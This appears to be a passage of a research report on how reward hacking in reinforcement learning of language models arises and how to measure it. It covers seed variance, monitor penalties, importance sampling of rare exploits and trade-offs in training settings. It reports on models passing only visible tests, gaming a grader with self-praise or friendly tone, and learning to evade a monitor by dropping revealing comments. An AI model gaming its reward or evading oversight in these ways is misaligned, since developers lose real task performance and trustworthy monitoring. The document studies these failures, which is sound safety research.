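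Reward hacking began earlier when the easiest problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with a hack. GRPO's normalisation supports that explanation, because a hack gets a larger advantage when most of its group fails. If the explanation is right, prompt order mainly changes selection. Drift may also play a part, since early training depends more on a few lucky samples when rarely hacked problems come first. The high spread for that order in the table agrees with this idea, but a single uncertain estimate is weak evidence.

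Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the threshold. They also cite work by Jessica Li at the AI company Prime Intellect (May 2026) as showing that both the training dynamics and how often a model hacks before training are informative about when hacking begins. These findings are compatible because a higher starting frequency shortens the path to the threshold for a given model and exploit, but models can differ in how strongly a sampled hack shifts their log-odds of hacking.

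### Replicates with different endings

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the final state of each of ten seeds, but not the step at which it began to hack. Each run trained Qwen3.5-4B for 120 steps on short Python problems, with one test visible in the prompt and the others hidden. The reward depended only on the visible test, apart from a small deduction for long code. The table compares this experiment with the two on the overwrite loophole.

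| Experiment | Seeds | Learning rate | Batch size (B) | Group size (G) | Criterion for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, main recipes | 10 per recipe | 0.00007, or 0.00003 in one | 256, or 512 and 1,024 in two | 16, or 32 and 64 in two | Half of a step's rollouts hack |
| Earlier runs on the same loophole | 3 | 0.00007 | 256 | 16 | More hacks than correct solutions in a step |
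| Jiang and colleagues, ten seeds | 10 | 0.00002, as in their main runs | 8, as in their main runs | 8 | Visible pass rate more than 30 points above full pass rate at step 120 |

Without any penalty for hacking, seven of the ten policies ended up hacking. They passed the visible test on at least 90% of 60 held-out problems, but passed all the tests on only one problem. Two policies had collapsed and passed nothing. Jiang and colleagues classify the remaining policy as "alive and honest".

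The tenth policy passed the visible test on five problems and the full tests on none, so none of its apparent successes was a real solution. It was not labeled as hacking because it passed only 8% of visible tests, which made a 30-point gap impossible. The ten runs therefore contain no clear case in which chance eliminated the exploit and honest problem-solving survived. Three runs failed differently, by losing almost all ability to earn reward.

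Even taken at face value, seven out of ten is compatible with a true hacking rate from about 35% to 93%. The experiment also used only one batch size, so it can't show whether runs with smaller batches lose the exploit more often.

Repeated runs can split more sharply when a penalty nearly cancels the exploit's advantage. In other runs, Jiang and colleagues subtracted a monitor's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, from the reward. With one monitor, hacks made up an average of 51% of passing solutions late in training, with a 95% interval of 18% to 84% from six seeds. That interval implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 41 percentage points, close to the maximum possible of 50 (derived here), so most of the six policies must have hacked either nearly always or hardly ever.

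The earlier overwrite experiments showed a similar division. In one test, hacks lost the main reward, but the monitor erred 10% of the time. A hack earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. Hacking spread in one of three runs, beginning around step 50, when a few hacks escaped the penalty in quick succession.

This is how drift should look when the reward gap is small and the reward is noisy. It doesn't prove drift, because a monitor can also become less accurate as the policy changes. If the monitor fails in some runs and not in others, selection itself differs between seeds. Early chance events could still have made the runs diverge, but we can't tell from the final hacking rates how much of the difference arose before the monitor failed.

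Some longer runs by Jiang and colleagues also give evidence on whether a lost behaviour can return. Under a stronger penalty, one policy submitted an empty file in all 60 held-out attempts at step 120, but in only 17% of attempts at step 240. Another policy, trained with a different monitor, submitted only empty files at steps 120, 240 and 360. The first result is consistent with the argument that loss is temporary in a softmax policy, and the second is consistent with the warning that the loss can outlast a run. However, a behaviour with a probability of up to about 5% could easily be absent from 60 attempts, so neither policy was necessarily close to losing the ability to answer.

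### Onset across different exploits

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers a different kind of variation, across rewarded features and data sets. Its environment, CHERRL, trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO against a language model that grades answers, and adds a bonus of 0.5 when an answer has a chosen feature. The features are particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of feature and data set.

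| Data set | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Range from different thresholds | Odds ratio with task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
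| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The ranges come from applying 12 pairs of thresholds to the same run, so they don't include variation between seeds, and the actual uncertainty is much larger. If the relative spread here were also around 40%, chance could easily reverse the order of the first three onsets but would be very unlikely to produce the sevenfold difference between the first and the last.

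The last column gives the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps. Features with a lower odds ratio tended to take over later (rank correlation −0.83, derived here). The reward gap may explain this. Every feature earns the same bonus, but answers containing a feature that tends to appear in good answers also get a higher average reward from the unaltered grader. This strengthens selection for the feature, even though it doesn't improve the answer.

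The size of the bonus had a less predictable effect. For the fixed format, the rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Under selection alone, a larger bonus would make this rise faster. GRPO's normalisation could offset the larger bonus if the bonus already caused most of the variation in reward within a group. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes instead that the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others. A two-behaviour model cannot represent this difficulty because it assumes that the policy can already produce the whole exploit.

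### Predictions and evidence

| Prediction | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Onset varies between replicates | Medians of five runs differ by 24% on average in the data from Deng and colleagues | Supported, though other random influences would have the same effect |
| A lower learning rate delays onset | Probably no run at 0.00003 reached the threshold | Supported by one recipe without an exact match |
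| A higher learning rate increases the relative spread | No two matched recipes have measurable onsets at different learning rates | Untested |
| A larger batch reduces the relative spread, except when Adam and a larger group cancel the effect | The estimate fell from 67% to 37% between 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt, with large uncertainty | Untested in practice |
| Raising η and B together in the right proportion leaves the relative spread unchanged | No matched recipes | Untested |
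| Larger groups speed up selection for a rare success under GRPO | More rollouts per prompt brought earlier onset | Supported, but the cause is uncertain |
| Independent sampling of exploits produces a relative spread of about 15% on the overwrite loophole | About 13% in three runs, but 28% and 46% in two sets of ten | Doubtful; the simplest version probably predicts too little variation |
| A larger reward gap makes an exploit spread faster | Features linked to task success took over earlier in CHERRL, but a larger bonus didn't speed up the fixed format | Mixed, with one case against the simplest version |
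| Chance eliminates a rare exploit more often in small batches | The seeds from Jiang and colleagues that didn't hack had almost stopped earning reward, and all used one batch size | Untested |
| A behaviour that seems lost can return | One policy resumed answering after 60 empty attempts | Weakly supported |
| Runs that branch late, once the exploit is common, vary less than complete runs | No branching experiment with an exploit | Untested |

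## How can drift and selection be measured in a real run, and can the settings be used to delay hacking?

Measuring drift with complete training runs takes a lot of compute, because each run gives only one onset time. But selection and drift are defined per step in the model, so an experimenter can also estimate them from many single updates, each starting from the same checkpoint.

### Branching from a checkpoint

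The measurement has four steps:

1. Save the policy's weights, the optimiser's running averages and the list of prompts for the next update.
2. Sample fresh rollouts for those prompts, apply one update, and record how much the exploit's log-odds change.
3. Restore the checkpoint and repeat, for example 200 times.
4. Calculate the mean and variance of the recorded changes. The mean estimates selection per step, and the variance estimates drift.

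The second step is hard to do by sampling, because a single update hardly changes the log-odds. If the exploit's probability is 1 in 100, estimating its new log-odds to within 0.005 would take about 4 million rollouts per branch. Scoring stored rollouts takes much less compute. Before branching, the experimenter collects exploit rollouts and other rollouts from the checkpoint, then calculates how each update changes their log-probabilities. For a small update, the average change for the exploits minus the average change for the others equals the change in the exploit's log-odds (derived here). The updates must not use the stored rollouts, because an update affects the rollouts it trains on more than similar ones.

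Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, used a similar design on four simulated robots, building on work by Rahn and colleagues. For each robot, they drew 10,000 minibatches, used each for a single update to the same starting policy, and recorded how much reward each updated policy earned. They warn that this takes a lot of computation for complex tasks, since every updated policy has to run in the simulator. With a language model, scoring stored rollouts avoids having to generate new ones for every updated policy.

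Generating the training rollouts still takes a lot of compute. If the changes are normally distributed, 200 branches estimate their variance with a standard error of 10%. With 256 rollouts per update, that takes about 51,000 rollouts, as many as a 200-step training run. Fifty branches need a quarter as many rollouts and give a standard error of 20%. The standard error of the mean change depends only on the total number of rollouts. In the running example with p = 0.01, reducing it to 10% of the mean takes about 10,000 rollouts, or 100 times the noise scale for that exploit (derived here).

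With Adam at the common averaging factor of 0.9, only a tenth of a new gradient's effect appears in the first step and the rest follows over later steps, so the variance after one step would be about 100 times too small. The experimenter can correct this by subtracting the change from a step with zero gradient, which contains only the effect of earlier batches, and multiplying the remainder by ten (derived here, assuming that the average of squared gradients hardly changes).

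If all branches use the same prompts, the variance between them comes only from rollout sampling, but their mean applies only to those prompts. Repeating the measurement with other prompts shows how much prompt choice matters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) similarly separated sources of variation by training with eight seeds on each of three independent sets of rollouts. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the choice of rollouts or from unexplained differences between runs. Three sets are too few to estimate the effect of rollout choice precisely.

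### Isolating interference noise

Interference noise, the random push from unrelated rollouts, can be measured by repeating the updates without the exploit rollouts. Under GRPO, it is better to leave out every group that contains an exploit, because a successful exploit also lowers the advantages of the other rollouts in its group. The sum over the remaining rollouts should still be divided by the original batch size. The variance of these updates estimates the interference noise per step. If their mean is not zero, other training is pushing consistently in one direction, which acts like selection.

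These measurements also give the threshold frequency without converting the nominal learning rate to the log-odds scale (derived here, assuming that selection is proportional to p and interference is constant):

p* ≈ p × (interference variance per step) / (mean rise per step due to exploit rollouts)

For example, suppose that at p = 0.001 exploit rollouts raise the log-odds by an average of 0.005 per step, and interference has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then p* is about 0.00008, so the exploit is already well above it.

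If exploits are so rare that few branches contain one, the experimenter can replace an ordinary rollout with a stored exploit and recalculate the advantages. Comparing the updates with and without the exploit gives h, the effect of one sampled exploit on the log-odds. The experimenter must still estimate p, the probability that a rollout is an exploit. For a batch of B rollouts, selection per step is then about Bph, and the variance from sampling exploits is about Bph².

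### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

Estimating p by direct sampling with a standard error of 20% of p takes about 25/p rollouts, which is 25,000 for an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 rollouts and 25 million for one that appears in 1 in a million. Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled about a million rollouts in total, about twenty times as many as one of their default runs on the larger model generates. An exploit that never appears in that sample is therefore unlikely to appear in such a run, unless other training makes it more common first. Longer runs would need larger samples.

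Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the principle for rare outputs over a range of inputs: sample from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then reweight the results. For an exploit, a proposal distribution q supplies the opening of a response, y, and the policy completes it. The estimate is

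p(exploit) ≈ average of [1 if the completion is an exploit, otherwise 0] × π(y)/q(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy would have written that opening itself. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every opening that the policy can. In practice, it is usually too low when q rarely produces the openings that most often lead to exploits. Suppose a policy exploits by accident in 1 in 1,000 rollouts and deliberately in 1 in 10 million. If q produces almost only deliberate openings, most estimates will be near 1 in 10 million.

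The research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on programming problems with deliberately flawed graders. Its earlier attempt to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning had largely failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many apparent hacks were honest but faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed weak tests. The group therefore switched to supervised fine-tuning, training models to imitate example exploits.

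For the importance-sampling study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an openly released model, and saved checkpoints during training. It also trained a copy, called the donor, on exploitative solutions with the reasoning left out. When the donor was allowed to reason, its reasoning often led to an exploit but still resembled the original model's. EleutherAI used the first words of this reasoning as openings for the model under study. It calls this method reasoning interpolation.

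At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to an exploit in 4.1% of attempts. Openings from a donor in another model family led to one in 3.8% of attempts, but the model under study was far less likely to generate those openings itself. Openings written by Claude led to an exploit in 0.5% of attempts.

The table compares the resulting estimates with exploit rates measured by direct sampling.

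| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate | Estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.003 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 3.9 |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.7 |

The estimates were most wrong when exploits were rare, which is when direct sampling needs the most samples. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. The later estimates above 100% are impossible as probabilities and show that a few samples with very large weights can dominate the average.

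EleutherAI traced the early failures to accidental exploits, because openings that suggest an exploit from the start miss them. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits found by direct sampling followed reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would exceed a rate of 10%. It scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that an exploit type that exceeded 10% was ranked above one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 with the later one, while openings written by Claude scored 0.27 and 0.52.

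Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so most of the test consisted of recognising which model had learned from exploits. The exploit-trained model supplied six positive cases and two negative ones. A random ranking would put both negatives below all six positives about 1 time in 28 (derived here), so getting this order right is encouraging but weak evidence. The write-up also describes separate training and test exploits, but gives the number of training problems as 611, which is the size of the test set. If the model trained on the test exploits, it was even easier to predict that they would become common.

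The trend alone is not enough to measure drift. Selection from sampled exploits is Bph, so if the estimate of p is 1,000 times too low, selection also looks 1,000 times too weak, which can put an exploit on the wrong side of the threshold frequency. Fine-tuning on examples also cannot show how often an exploit disappears by chance, because the examples keep reintroducing it.

Newer methods may reduce the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights those answers. It warns that finding one failure does not show how likely it is. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original model but uses more of the sampling budget on partial responses that look informative.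 This avoids a biased proposal distribution, but partial responses may show no sign of an accidental exploit until the model writes the final code.

### How many runs are enough?

Branching measures drift over one step. Checking the predicted spread of onset times still takes complete runs. With n normally distributed onset times, the logarithm of the sample variance itself has a variance of about 2/(n − 1), and the difference between two settings has twice that. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is 2.8 times its standard error. If the variances differ by a factor R, the number of runs per setting is therefore (derived here)

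n ≈ 1 + 31.4/(log R)²

Under plain gradient descent, quadrupling the batch size should halve the standard deviation of onset for an exploit above p*, so the variance ratio R is 4 and the test needs about 17 runs per setting. If the variance only halves, the test needs about 66 runs per setting. A one-sided test, as assumed earlier, needs about 14 runs in the first case and 53 in the second. The table applies the formula to the relative spread because some changes to the settings also shift the mean onset.

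| Change in settings | Factor by which the squared relative spread changes | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the prompts, plain gradient descent | ¼ | 17 |
| Four times the prompts, Adam | ½ | 66 |
| Sixteen times the prompts, Adam | ¼ | 17 |
| Twice the learning rate, either optimiser | 2 | 66 |

Skewed onset times require more runs. If they had the same long tail as the delay of an exploit that survives from far below p*, the numbers of runs needed would rise from 17 to about 37 and from 66 to about 145 (derived here). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that error rates can be inaccurate when the data violate a test's assumptions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot of, say, ten seeds before choosing the final number. A pilot can also reveal whether the runs form two groups, although ten seeds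 may barely be enough. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a test on five seeds found no clear evidence of two groups, and the second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

Many studies use ten seeds or fewer. Deng and colleagues ran ten per recipe, while Jiang and colleagues ran up to 17 for some monitor penalties. A test with 66 runs at each of two learning rates would take about 6,500 GPU-hours at 49 GPU-hours per run, or about 1,800 with the smaller model in Deng and colleagues' data, which takes about 13 GPU-hours per run.

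If branching from several checkpoints gives a precise prediction of the spread of onset times, the experimenter can compare one set of complete runs with that prediction instead of with a second set. About ten runs would then be enough to detect a standard deviation twice as large as predicted (derived here, ignoring error in the prediction).

### Trade-offs in delaying hacking

The learning rate, batch size and group size don't distinguish an exploit from a correct solution that earns the same reward, so any setting that slows reward hacking may also slow learning the task.

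Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps before hacking becomes common, but it also doubles the number needed to learn the task. If the developer trains for longer to compensate, the delay largely disappears. A lower learning rate also reduces noise, which makes a rare exploit more likely to survive. In the earlier direct-update example, lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the exploit's chance of taking over from 15% to 27%.

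A smaller batch can eliminate more exploits by chance, but it can also eliminate rare correct solutions to hard problems. In the earlier example with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, reducing the batch size from 1,024 to 64 cut an exploit's chance of taking over from 89% to 22%. It would do the same to a correct method with the same starting probability and reward gap. Small batches also protect poorly against several exploits at once. If ten exploits each had an independent 22% chance of surviving, all ten would disappear in about 8% of runs. Under the ordinary softmax update, behaviors disappear completely much less often, so a smaller batch mainly makes the onset of hacking less predictable.

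Smaller groups delay the first sampled exploits and, under GRPO, slow the learning of rare successes more than common ones. Reducing the group size from 64 to 4 lowers the advantage of a lone success from 7.9 to 1.7, while a solution that succeeds half the time still gets an advantage of about 1. Smaller groups help if the rare successes are mostly exploits, but they slow useful learning if those successes are the model's first correct answers to hard problems.

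A setting delays hacking more than it slows learning only if it weakens selection for the exploit more than selection for correct solutions. Branching can test this directly, because the same updates show how the log-odds of both behaviours change. An experimenter could compare several settings at one checkpoint before starting complete runs, although the comparison may change later in training. Adam also adjusts gradually to the noise level of a new batch size, and single updates don't show this adjustment.

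Prompt order may offer a better trade-off. The orders that Deng and colleagues chose with their simulator delayed onset and raised clean accuracy (the share of correct solutions without hacking before onset) by 4.7% relative to simpler orders. However, the model trained for almost twice as long to achieve that small gain, so either accuracy had already levelled off or the new orders also slowed learning.

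### Clean runs and fair comparisons

A single run without hacking is weak evidence about the next run with the same recipe. If hacking occurs in 70% of runs, as it did among the ten unpenalised seeds from Jiang and colleagues, an experimenter who trains once has a 30% chance of seeing none. After one clean run, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hacking rate is 95%. The limit falls to 45% after five runs if all are clean and to 26% after ten, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring it below 5%.

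A clean run is also weak evidence about what would happen with more training. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues penalised solutions that a text-based monitor flagged as suspicious. Hacks made up 4.7% of passing solutions over steps 20 to 120, but 19.8% over steps 140 to 240 in the runs that continued. The policy had largely stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. Selection for evading the monitor caused this increase, and repeating only the first 120 steps would not have exposed it.

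Comparing recipes at equal steps can favour one that simply learns less. With one monitor penalty, none of Jiang and colleagues' ten policies produced a passing hack in the evaluation at step 360, but they solved only 2% of problems honestly because 90% of their submissions were empty. With another monitor, the policies also produced no hacks at that step, but they passed 22% of problems honestly, so a comparison based only on hacking would rate the two penalties equally despite this difference.

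Experimenters should therefore also compare the share of hacks when each run first reaches the same accuracy on a grader without the loophole. They should report runs that never reach that accuracy instead of dropping them. Accuracy must be measured on enough problems to match the runs reliably. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. For an accuracy near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

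The problems should also resemble the training task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models that hacked did worse than cleanly trained models on the kind of task they were trained on, but some hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model. If runs were matched by a general score like this, a recipe could look as capable as a clean one after hacking had already damaged the skill it was meant to teach.
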